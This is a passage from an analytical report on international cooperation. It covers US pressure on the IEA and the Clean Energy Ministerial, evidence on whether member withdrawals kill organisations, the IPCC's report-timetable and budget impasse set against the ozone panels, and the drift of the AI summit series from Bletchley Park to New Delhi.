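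These choices changed the programme, but earlier work continued. In Busan, members also reviewed the two main items from the previous year's meeting in Brazil, a plan for low-carbon fuels and an agenda for power grids. In 2025, India became the seventeenth country in the 2018 carbon capture initiative. The nuclear initiative took part in a session at the officials' meeting in Brussels in June 2026. According to Clean Energy Ministerial's *2026 CEM Senior Officials’ Meeting Key Takeaways* (2026), the meeting brought together nearly 300 people from more than 25 countries to prepare for a ministerial in Riyadh.

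No American administration has left the forum or tried to close it, so the secretariat's move, which would have helped it survive either event, cannot yet be credited with its survival. The forum's structure is another possible explanation, because members join the projects they like and ignore the rest. In Busan, for example, the European Union, China, India, Brazil, Finland, Spain and Norway endorsed a declaration on sustainable lifestyles, and the United States is not listed as a supporter. A government that dislikes part of the programme therefore has little reason to leave and little opportunity to block it.

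A forum that lets each member choose which parts to join cannot commit any of them to much. That arrangement is not possible in a process that requires every member to accept the same rule.

### Pressure on the new host

Moving to Paris made dependence on the United States weaker and less direct but didn't end it, because the United States is a member of the IEA. Western governments founded the agency in 1974 to coordinate their response to oil shortages, and it later took on renewable energy and climate. The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, wants the agency to return to its original purpose. Dawn reports that at the agency's ministerial meeting in February 2026, Wright gave it about a year to drop net zero, the goal of balancing greenhouse gas emissions with removals, or risk an American exit.

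Reporters disagreed on who prevailed. Giordano (2026), in *US succeeds in erasing climate from global energy body's priorities*, describes a tense meeting at which the Americans got climate change removed from the list of main priorities. Down To Earth's *IEA ministers expand critical minerals mandate, deepen global partnerships* stresses that ministers from 54 countries reaffirmed their support for clean energy despite American opposition. The chair's summary, published by the IEA (2026), allows both readings because it praises an "all-fuels and all-technologies approach" and also mentions the shift to electrified and sustainable energy. The technical work on clean energy seems to have kept its place at the agency, though its climate purpose has become less prominent.

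This did not satisfy the US government. In September, Wright again said that the United States might leave if the two sides could not agree on climate, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026). The United States has so far had more influence on the agency's agenda by staying in than it could have had from outside.

If the United States left the IEA, it would not automatically leave the CEM, which has always had members outside the agency. Its exit could still leave the agency with less money and less willing to support the offices it houses. Even so, governments have continued to place work there. Mission Innovation, a related process on energy research that began in 2015, is also moving its secretariat to the agency, according to SolarQuarter's *International Energy Agency to Host Mission Innovation Secretariat at Paris Headquarters*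 (2026). The IEA (2026) has announced that it and Germany will jointly host the ministerial meetings of both processes in Paris in 2027. A summit series depends less on governments volunteering to host when an organisation can share the hosting.

### What happens when members leave

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) is the most thorough study so far of how dangerous it is when a member carries out a threat like Wright's and leaves. It followed 532 international organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died without a successor. All of them had a secretariat, so the study does not cover summit series.

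The study uses the Cox model, the same survival method that Debre and Dijkstra applied to staff size. For each year, it records whether a member announced its withdrawal, and then compares the risk of death in the following year with that of similar organisations that nobody had left. The comparison allows for region, subject, number of members and the world wars, and for these data were available on 485 organisations. The published coefficients convert into these hazard ratios, where 1 means no difference in risk:

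| Who leaves | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| Each further member in the same year | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| A founding member | 5.3 | 1.4 to 20 |
| An economically powerful member | Close to 0 | See below |

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that an average exit does not make an organization's death more likely, and neither do several exits together. They argue that governments usually leave because they disagree with the other members, who may then find it easier to work together. Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission, for instance, left a more united group of countries opposed to whaling. The Central European Free Trade Agreement lost 63 per cent of its members to the EU in 2004 and survived by admitting new ones.

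A more cautious reading is warranted because an interval from 0.4 to 6.4 is consistent both with an exit that cuts the risk by more than half and with one that multiplies it by six. An earlier draft by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that the risk rose when a larger share of members left. That result disappeared in the published version, so the evidence on group exits depends a good deal on how the analysis is set up.

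A founding member's exit is the clearest warning sign that an organisation may collapse, though founders may leave because it is already failing. OCAM, a group of former French colonies in Africa, lost several founders as its members quarrelled over its purpose and their ties with France. The quarrel probably caused both the exits and the organisation's dissolution in 1985.

### Does a powerful member's exit help?

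The most surprising result is the coefficient of −36.989 on the exit of economically powerful members, which the study defines as those whose economies are in the top fifth of an organisation's membership or among its three largest. This would mean that such an exit removes practically all of the organisation's risk of death, which no real event could do.

A model usually produces a number like this when the event being studied never happens in one of the groups. Here that would mean that no organisation died in the year directly after a powerful member announced its exit. The study records 100 such exits, and an average organisation has about a 0.7 per cent chance of dying in a given year. If a powerful member's exit made no difference, one would expect 100 × 0.007 = 0.7 deaths, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in two, so the absence of deaths would be unsurprising. Von Borzyskowski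 and Vabulas report mostly similar results over longer periods, but the main estimate is no reason to think that losing a rich member is good for an organisation.

Powerful members left 51 organisations, and only five of these eventually ceased to exist. The United States announced its withdrawal from 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011. All 12 survived, and it later rejoined six. So organisations usually survive the loss of a leading member, at least if they are established enough to have a treaty and an office.

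The five that closed included the informatics bureau, which shut in 1988, and three commodity bodies, among them the International Bauxite Association. Australia, which mined 30 per cent of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it would leave, and the association later dissolved. A producers' group cannot do its job without the largest producer, even if the other members are willing to pay. The same might apply to a body that sets rules for a technology that only a few countries make.

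### When an exit leads to reform

An international organisation can reform after a member leaves, though governments often fear that it will collapse. The United States announced in 1983 that it would leave UNESCO, complaining about its growing budget. President George W. Bush brought the country back two decades later, saying that UNESCO had reformed. In the mid-1990s the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization, which it thought was ineffective and duplicated the work of other bodies. The organisation lost a quarter of its budget, cut staff and restructured. The United States did not return, but Britain and Germany remained because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland gave extra money.

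About 40 per cent of withdrawals end in a return. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that organisations had a lower risk of death after exits followed by a return, and a somewhat higher risk after exits without one. This comparison is flawed because a government can only rejoin an organisation that still exists, so the pattern could appear even if returns did not help organisations survive.

Reform also makes the number of surviving organisations a poor measure of what an exit did to them. An organisation may survive because it has become more efficient, or because it has dropped the work that a powerful member disliked. In the second case, the organisation still exists but may no longer pursue its original agenda. For the staff and governments who valued the old work, that could be worse than a smaller organisation that kept its purpose.

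Reform does not guarantee lasting support either. The United States returned to UNESCO in 2003, left again in 2018, rejoined in 2023 and announced a third departure in 2025. An organisation that reforms to satisfy one administration may face another before the changes are complete.

### The order to leave 66 organisations

Trump's memorandum of 7 January 2026 ordered 66 American withdrawals in a day, well beyond anything in these data. The United States had announced 12 in about ninety years. The list in the Federal Register has 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it. At least 17 of them deal with energy, climate or the environment, including the UN climate convention, the IPCC and the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). Others are highly specialised, such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee and a forum of European road research laboratories. The list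 also includes the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which began in the 1990s by finding civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists. It does not include the Clean Energy Ministerial or the IEA.

The order gives one reason for all 66 bodies, that membership, participation or support is "contrary to the interests of the United States". It does not include the Secretary of State's findings on each body. The review that led to it continues, so more bodies may be added.

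The legal effect of an order to withdraw depends on the body. If a treaty governs membership, the government has to give notice and wait. Withdrawal from the climate convention, for example, takes effect a year after the UN receives the notice. The IPCC and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise have no treaty of their own, so a government can leave by no longer sending people or money.

Many of the UN entries are not organisations that a country can join or leave. The Department of Economic and Social Affairs is part of the UN's own staff, and the UN Register of Conventional Arms is a system for reporting weapons transfers. The memorandum defines withdrawal from these as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". The United States remains a member of the UN, whose regular budget pays for several of these entries. According to IISD, a sustainable development research institute,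 Secretary-General António Guterres replied that the UN Charter legally obliges members to pay their assessed contributions to that budget and to peacekeeping.

The Senate approved the climate convention in 1992, but the Constitution does not specify who may end a treaty. Presidents have ended treaties alone, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to rule on whether they may. The memorandum is also subject to congressional appropriations, so Congress can affect how much of the support ends.

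### The case for leaving, and the replies

In a statement summarised by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the bodies were redundant, mismanaged or ineffective, or promoted agendas contrary to American interests and sovereignty. The administration also said the decision was part of a reassessment of how it spends taxpayers' money abroad.

The charge of redundancy has some merit. At the start of 2026, a government interested in international energy policy could take part in the IEA, IRENA, the International Energy Forum, the Clean Energy Ministerial, Mission Innovation, the International Solar Alliance and UN Energy. GPAI's members merged it with the OECD's work partly to avoid paying for two secretariats, and the steering committee of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise has complained of overlap. Members rarely close an organisation on their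 own initiative, and Julia Gray's figures on zombie organisations suggest that many meet for years without achieving their main aim.

The American case is weakened by lumping different complaints together. Members can check a claim of waste against a body's accounts and try to correct the problem. But better management will not help if the complaint is that the body promotes the wrong policy, and an efficient body might then be more objectionable than a badly run one. Without findings for each organisation, neither its staff nor the other governments can tell which reform, if any, would bring the United States back. This makes a return like the one to UNESCO in 2003 less likely.

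Simon Stiell, the head of the climate convention's secretariat, said that the withdrawal would harm the American economy, jobs and living standards, and that the United States could still rejoin. His statement addresses the claim that membership was against American interests, but not the claim that some of the bodies duplicate one another. Guterres's reply about dues is similarly limited, because a legally required payment can still be badly spent.

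### The first nine months

Most of the effects known by late 2026 are early and partial. The day after the memorandum, the American treasury announced that the country was also leaving the Green Climate Fund, the largest international fund for climate projects. IRENA (2026) reports record attendance of more than 1,500 people at its yearly assembly that month. Most of them must have made their plans before the order, and attendance predicts little, as the record crowd at the last cyberspace conference showed. The more serious effects will appear when organisations have to adopt budgets without American money.

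The clearest change is that the United States has said it will return to the International Energy Forum, which was on the January list. The forum brings together countries that produce oil and gas and countries that buy them. The United States announced its return at the forum's seventeenth ministerial meeting, held in Riyadh on 11 October 2026. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *産油国と消費国の閣僚会合、8年ぶりにリヤドで 米国がIEF復帰を表明 日本は「結節点」を掲げる*, reports that the Americans recognised the forum as a neutral place for dialogue and a source of data-based research.

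Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas would expect either a reform of the organisation or a change in the politics of the country that left. Neither is apparent here. The administration that had ordered the exit was still in office, and the forum was already neutral and publishing data in January. The oil market, however, had changed. A crisis in the Middle East had disrupted supplies, attackers had struck Saudi infrastructure, and on 2 October the G7 had agreed on a coordinated release of oil stocks. Within nine months, these events had made a place where buyers and sellers could meet more useful.

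The forum is supposed to hold a ministerial meeting every two years, but the previous one had been in New Delhi in April 2018. Through the gap it had kept a permanent office in Riyadh, 67 member countries and a shared database of oil and gas statistics, so the United States could rejoin without anyone negotiating a new organisation during a crisis. The listed bodies that work on climate cannot expect the same treatment, because the administration objects to their purpose and an oil shortage does not change that.

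## Scientific assessment bodies and the governments that control them

The IPCC was on the same American list, but its remaining member governments have caused it more trouble than the American withdrawal has. In autumn 2026, their long dispute over the timetable for the next major report spread to the budget and nearly left the panel unable to spend money it already had. The expert panels of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, have reported to governments since 1989 without a comparable dispute over their deadlines.

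### How the climate panel produces a report

The IPCC belongs to its 195 member governments. At the start of each assessment cycle they elect a Bureau of climate experts from every region, which serves until the cycle's reports are complete. It includes the Chair and the leaders of three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways of reducing emissions. A report then goes through these steps:

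1. Experts draft an outline, and the member governments approve it.
2. Governments and accredited observer organisations nominate authors, and the working group's leaders choose among them.
3. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review.
4. The authors write a second draft, which experts and governments review.
5. Governments comment on a near-final version.
6. Delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and accept the full report as a whole.

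The 2021 physical science report had 234 volunteer authors, who had to answer more than 78,000 review comments. Because of this workload, each working group has a technical support unit, a small office that manages drafts and meetings. A co-chair's government usually pays for it. The Geneva secretariat organises the panel's sessions and looks after its trust fund.

| Part of the design | Who controls it | What it mainly protects |
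|---|---|---|
| Choice of authors | Working group leaders | Expertise |
| Expert reviews | Authors, who must answer each comment | Expertise |
| Technical support units | The governments that pay for them | Expertise |
| Election of the Bureau | Member governments, by vote | Legitimacy |
| Approval of outlines and summaries | Member governments, by consensus | Legitimacy |
| Trust fund | Member governments | Legitimacy, because most of it helps poorer countries take part |
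| Geneva secretariat | WMO and UNEP, with the panel | Continuity of both |

Governments approve the summary line by line, which is the most unusual part of the process. Authors sit in the room and can reject a sentence that conflicts with their chapters, so governments find it hard to insert a false claim, but they can still delete true ones. In 2014 Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter on international agreements, complained in an open letter that delegates had deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject.

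In exchange for such losses, the panel gets a text that every government in the room has accepted, which makes it awkward for any of them to dispute the science later. But governments can still object to a report after approving it. The members approved a special report on 1.5 degrees of warming in October 2018. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" it.

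### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

A good group of scientists could write a better summary in less time without governments. The usual explanation for involving governments anyway comes from David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who argued in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003) that scientific information influences policy when the people it addresses see it as credible, salient and legitimate. Information is credible if its evidence and arguments are technically sound, salient if it bears on a decision somebody has to make and arrives in time, and legitimate if whoever produced it was fair to people with different interests and values.

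The evidence is a set of comparative case studies on subjects such as groundwater under the American Great Plains, seasonal climate forecasts and air pollution in Europe. In the European case, researchers at an institute near Vienna, founded by countries from both sides of the Cold War, built a computer model of acid rain, and governments could check the data on their own emissions. Negotiators used the model to work out the cuts in a 1994 agreement on sulphur. By contrast, the members of the biodiversity treaty made little use of UNEP's 1995 Global Biodiversity Assessment, a vast review by well-qualified scientists that the members had not asked for.

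The three conditions are more reliable for identifying why an assessment might fail than for designing one that will succeed. Researchers judged most of the cases after they knew the outcome, and an assessment that changed policy looks salient in hindsight. Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to meet one condition can undermine another. Bringing in more countries can make a report more legitimate, but the extra time this takes may make the report too late for the decision it was meant to inform.

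### A new chair and an outside review

Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist who had chaired the IPCC since 1997, spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions. In 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have Watson replaced. The Bush administration then backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who defeated Watson by 76 votes to 49 in the April 2002 election. Many developing countries wanted a chair from a developing country, so American pressure was probably not the only reason Watson lost.

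The climate panel's findings did not weaken under Pachauri, whom Al Gore had called the "let's drag our feet" candidate. In 2001 the panel judged it likely (a chance of at least 66 per cent) that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In 2007, under Pachauri, it raised this to very likely (more than 90 per cent). This is only weak evidence that the panel can withstand a chair's interference, because the scientific evidence had grown and Pachauri never tried to suppress it. Still, a government that hopes to change the findings by changing the chair must also contend with authors whom the chair does not choose.

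The next shock was an error in the 2007 report on impacts, which said with no sound basis that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors had not dealt with their comments properly. In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures.

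The council's committee found that the process had worked well overall but needed firmer management. The members responded by creating an executive committee to act between sessions, a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors. They kept their Secretary and did not adopt the proposal for an executive director with the standing of a senior scientist. The reforms strengthened the checks on expertise but left the governments' powers unchanged. In Bangkok in March 2026, India complained that the executive committee had disregarded Indian proposals on the timetable, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports.

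### How American scientists stayed

The United States stopped taking part in the panel's work before formally leaving. In February 2025 it sent no delegation to the session in Hangzhou and kept Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and a co-chair of the working group on emissions, from travelling there. NASA also ended a contract for staff in that group's support unit. A support unit funded by one government is therefore a weak point in the panel's design, because that government can remove it without asking the other members.

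The choice of authors was better protected because observer organisations can also nominate them. A group of American universities put forward scientists when their government did not. About 50 American authors and reviewers were still taking part in spring 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. In Bangkok the members admitted 20 more observers, including the California Institute of Technology. Ko Barrett, an American official of WMO, served as the panel's interim secretary at its October session.

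### A small budget with a large hole

The IPCC runs on about $9 million a year, and Inside Climate News reports that its trust fund has fallen by roughly 30 per cent in recent years. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) reports that the United States had provided 30 per cent of all direct contributions since the panel began, but by the middle of 2025 had given nothing for that year. The other contributors would have to pay 43 per cent more to replace that share.

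In absolute terms this is little money. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who studies the panel, told Inside Climate News that five or six countries could fill the $2 million American gap with less than half a million each. So far they have not. In 2025 the fund received 3.8 million Swiss francs and paid out 6.9 million, as the secretariat reported in IPCC (2026). Its figures allow a simple projection of what happens if contributions stay at that level and spending follows the existing plans:

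| Year | Received (million francs) | Spent | Left at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 14.7 |
| 2026 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| 2027 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| 2028 | 3.8 | 7.6 | −0.1 |

The fund would run out at the end of 2028, with the seventh assessment unfinished. In June 2026 the deputy secretary, Ermira Fida, told a UN climate meeting in Bonn that only 19 per cent of that year's approved budget had arrived, according to the Pacific news service PINA. The shortfall may be less serious than it sounds, because governments often pay late. By the end of June 2025 the fund had received 1.2 million francs, less than a third of that year's total.

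The panel could also cut its spending to match its income. The secretariat calculated that if the panel held every meeting online from 2027 and stopped editing, translating and printing its reports, contributions at the 2025 level would more than cover its costs, and the fund would start to recover. But most of the money pays for delegates and scientists from poorer countries to attend meetings, so these cuts would keep the panel running but weaken its legitimacy. Before the online session of December 2026, more than 30 African countries warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief afterwards that fewer than ten had managed to take part.

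### The timetable of the seventh report

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress on climate change every five years in the global stocktake. The second stocktake ends at the UN climate conference in late 2028 and should guide the next round of national pledges. Keating (2026) recounts in *Q&A* that the IPCC's members agreed in January 2024 to publish the final synthesis of their seventh assessment in 2029. They did not agree on dates for the three working group reports that have to come before it.

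Nobody had expected this to be difficult. In earlier cycles governments routinely followed the scientists' advice on timing, writes Øvrebø (2026), in *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp*. This time the members failed in Istanbul and Sofia in 2024, in Hangzhou and Lima in 2025, and in Bangkok and Addis Ababa in 2026. By the last of these meetings they had narrowed the choice to four schedules, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

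| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The members largely agree on the timing of the physical science report but disagree about the other two. The earliest and latest dates proposed for the final report are only ten months apart, but the members have argued over them for almost three years because the stocktake falls between those dates.

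Many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want the IPCC to publish all three reports in 2028 (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Vanuatu argued in Lima that a delay would deprive countries of information they need for major negotiations. Antigua and Barbuda pointed out that a cycle of about six and a half years would match the previous two.

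Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, China and Kenya are among the countries that want more time. They say that overlapping reviews would overwhelm governments that have few specialists, and that scientists in developing countries need longer to publish research the reports can use. India called the stocktake "extraneous" to the panel's work. Kenya called a slower schedule a "great equaliser", and still insisted at the November 2026 climate conference that its objection was about capacity, not politics (Matiashe, 2026, *Kenya Says IPCC Report Delay Debate Is About Capacity, Not Politics*).

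Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima talks for the Quaker UN Office, thought some of these concerns were genuine, including those about how climate models treat fairness between countries. But Fielder-Cook noted that small islands and many of the poorest countries, which have even less capacity, had not raised the same objections about review times. Lisa Schipper, a geographer at the University of Bonn and a former IPCC author, called the refusal to set a deadline a tactic for playing down climate science. Capacity may well explain Kenya's position better than it explains the positions of Saudi Arabia and Russia, both large producers of oil and gas.

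The benefit of a faster schedule is smaller than some of its supporters imply. The stocktake's technical phase, when experts go through the evidence, ends in June 2028, and under all four options only the physical science report would be ready by then. The other two reports could still inform the political talks at the end of that year. A task group examined the mismatch between the report and stocktake schedules after 2017 and considered cycles of five, seven and ten years, but ended in deadlock.

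### From a late report to a blocked budget

The dispute gradually disrupted other business. The Chair, Jim Skea, left the timetable off the provisional agenda in Bangkok because governments had shown no flexibility. Saudi Arabia and India would not start without it, and members took most of the first day to add it. They also could not approve the minutes of the three previous sessions, because Germany and France wanted the minutes to show which countries had said what, and Saudi Arabia and India did not.

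In Addis Ababa, the members failed to agree on a 2027 budget because some thought the proposed spending favoured one timetable. Skea suspended the session on 16 October. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting quotes him calling it a "profound disappointment". *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) describes an open letter about the money and the missing dates, published in November by people writing the coming reports.

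The immediate danger was legal. The fund still held millions of francs, but the secretariat may not spend them without an agreed budget, as Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained. In the spring Skea had told Inside Climate News that he had no "existential angst" about the panel's funding. By December he was calling the situation existential, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session.

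The members met online from 1 December and agreed early on the 4th on a partial budget for 2027. They put off talks on the timetable again, until a session in Singapore in March. The panel's press release said that work on all planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called this "misleading" because the work would go on under very difficult conditions.

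Skea had said in April that publication by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the side that preferred a slower timetable has won most of what it wanted without persuading the majority, because every decision needs consensus and failure to reach it causes delay.

### Why the majority does not simply vote

The panel's written principles ask members to do their best to reach consensus. If they cannot, they may settle procedural matters under WMO's general regulations, which provide for votes. Members already vote to elect a chair. Antigua and Barbuda has called the timetable a procedural matter, so there is at least a case for voting on it.

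The majority has good reasons to hesitate before calling a vote. The outvoted countries would still attend the approval sessions, where they could contest every line of the finished summaries. They could also dismiss the result as a report by and for rich countries, although many poor countries support the faster schedule. A vote might produce the reports on time but damage the general acceptance that makes them useful.

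In the dispute over the minutes, India also argued that because the panel works by consensus, it does not matter how many countries spoke for or against a proposal. Taken strictly, this gives a few members as much weight as all the others together. The same rule gives small states such as Vanuatu a protection they rarely have elsewhere, since they are as entitled to use it as Saudi Arabia is.

The members could try to change the rules, but that would also take agreement. They should review their procedures every five years and were due to do so in Bangkok. They decided instead to return to the subject at future sessions, "as appropriate".

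### The panel on the four tests

The IPCC still exists, and its agenda has lasted. It is preparing the same three kinds of report as in the previous cycle, and governments have approved the outlines. But the reports have no delivery date. Timing matters more for an assessment than for most documents, because a report on options for 2028 loses much of its value in 2029.

The panel has also kept its experts so far. By June 2026 the working groups had chosen all their authors and were working on first drafts. In the group on emissions, 59 per cent of authors are new to the panel and 52 per cent come from developing countries. This turnover is deliberate. The greater risk is that volunteers will drop out because nobody can tell them when their work will end.

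The panel's legitimacy is harder to judge. Representatives of 89 members went to Lima, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), and 106 to Bangkok, just over half the membership. The United States has left, and contributions have fallen. But governments are unlikely to fight for three years over the date of a report they consider worthless. They still accept the panel's reports as the official account of the science, which is partly why some of them want to control the timing.

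### How the ozone panels work

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 6 requires governments to review their controls at least every four years using expert advice, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each review. The three panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and technology and economics.

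The parties to the treaty choose the leaders of the panels, and the science panel's leaders then recruit its authors. Governments nominate the technology panel's members and jointly appoint them for up to four years at a time. Many come from industry, because the people who make or use a new refrigerant are often the ones who know whether it works. They serve as individuals and have to disclose their interests.

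Governments receive the reports without approving them line by line. The scientists agree on the summary among themselves after outside review. A government that dislikes a finding can object at the next meeting but cannot delay publication. The science panel issued ten full assessments between 1989 and 2022. Watson helped lead the early ones before chairing the IPCC.

The treaty then gives governments a quick way to act on the assessments. They can tighten the limits on a listed chemical through an adjustment, which binds every party after six months without new ratification. In 1992, a year after an assessment had found faster ozone loss, they moved the end of CFC production in rich countries from 2000 to 1996. The treaty allows adjustments to pass by a two-thirds vote, but the parties have relied on consensus.

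### Better design or an easier problem?

Much of the difference between the ozone and climate assessments comes from their subjects. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone accounting for about a quarter, and these companies had less reason to resist regulation once they had substitutes to sell. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and some governments depend on them for most of their revenue, so a report on replacing oil threatens far more people than one on replacing aerosol propellants.

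The IPCC's history supports this explanation. It completed six assessments under the same consensus rule that blocks it now. In 2005 it finished a special report with the Montreal Protocol's technology panel on chemicals that replace CFCs but warm the climate. Governments approved the report's summary line by line. The consensus rule becomes an obstacle when some members have a strong reason to block agreement, and the stocktake has given them such a reason.

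Hard cases under the Montreal Protocol suggest that design matters too. Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill soil pests, was difficult to replace for crops such as strawberries. In November 2003 the parties could not agree on how much the United States and others could keep using, and had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following March. Governments argued bitterly, partly over the experts' advice, but they did so after the experts had reported, and they did not have to approve the experts' text before talks could begin.

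In 2018 scientists found that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The parties to the Montreal Protocol asked its assessment panels for more information, which the panels supplied, and emissions fell after China stepped up enforcement. The problem was easier than most in climate policy because China had little to gain from defending illegal factories. Even so, the panels could start work without first negotiating a deadline.

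The Montreal Protocol's fixed interval between assessments is probably the feature the IPCC could most usefully copy. Negotiators agreed on it in 1987, before any government could know whether a report would arrive at a bad moment. The IPCC's members are trying to agree on dates when each can already see which conference a report would reach or miss. They would have a better chance of agreeing on a schedule for the eighth assessment if they negotiated it before the political calendar of the 2030s gave anyone a reason to object.

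## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva

Governments have met at four AI summits since November 2023, and a fifth is due in Geneva in June 2027. The summits have continued without a treaty, a list of members or a fixed schedule like the one governments agreed in 1987 for reviewing the ozone layer. Each host has decided the purpose of its own summit, and each new summit has depended on someone volunteering to host it. The first was about the dangers of the most capable AI systems, while the declaration governments endorsed at the fourth does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

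### Four hosts

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the first meeting, called the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. He wanted to draw attention to the speed of AI development and its risks, according to UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of papers in which the Swiss communications and foreign ministries advised their government on hosting a summit. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China. They were most worried about "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their agenda for these systems was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and for each country to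 develop policies to deal with them, including ways to test models.

South Korea and Britain jointly organised the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met online and declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity were "interrelated goals". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer statement, which the Australian government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) prints in full. Six of its thirteen substantive paragraphs deal with safety. The ministers also planned to define when a frontier model's risks would become severe, for instance if it could meaningfully help a terrorist group make a biological weapon. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

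France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India. According to the Swiss ministries, the summit focused on using AI in the public interest and presenting France as a centre of innovation, and governments outbid one another with investment promises worth hundreds of billions. ThePrint reports that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

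The United States and Britain declined to sign the series' third declaration for different reasons. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, used the summit to attack "hand-wringing about safety". Britain, which had founded the series fifteen months earlier, said that the text gave too little practical clarity about governance and did not deal enough with national security.

India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and opened it to the public. About 300,000 people came, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), and S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, described this as a deliberate effort to democratise the summit. India also wanted investment, and *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its IT minister expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology over the next two years.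 The United States and Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration this time, along with China, Russia and Iran.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Endorsed by | 28 countries, EU | Leaders of 10 countries, EU; ministers of 27 countries, EU | 58 countries, EU, African Union | 87 countries, EU, one UN agency |
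| Notable absences | Russia | China, Brazil, Ireland | United States, Britain | Nigeria, Türkiye |
| Place of advanced AI | The main concern | One of three priorities | Praise for the first two summits; a note of the promises made there | None by name; "secure and trusted AI" is one of seven themes |
| Next step on safety | Shared evidence and national policies | Thresholds for severe risk, before Paris | More work on transparency and information integrity | A voluntary shared collection of tools and benchmarks |

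### The summits on the four tests

The summits have become a series, but they are getting further apart. The gap between them has grown from about seven months to nine, then twelve, and will be sixteen before Geneva. Some of the early speed was unusual, since the UK government (2023) announced on the opening day at Bletchley Park that the next hosts were confirmed.

The series does much worse on its agenda. On a strict count, neither of the two items from Bletchley Park carried over to New Delhi. A generous reader might count one, matching New Delhi's collection of tools with the earlier promise to develop ways to test models. The wording also changed between 2023, when the governments called a deeper understanding of the risks "especially urgent", and 2026, when they wrote that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important".

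This was partly agenda drift and partly a deliberate choice. The leaders in Seoul agreed to add innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and many of the governments from Bletchley Park took part in that decision through their ministers. But the declarations record no decision to stop work on the thresholds for severe risk. The ministers had set themselves a deadline for that work, but the next host had other priorities, and the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

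The test of experts is hard to apply because the summits employ none. Velasco and colleagues pointed out that the first hosts knew a good deal about AI safety and that later ones might know less. The specialists have mostly kept working outside the series, in the government institutes and on the international scientific report. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, presented its latest edition in New Delhi.

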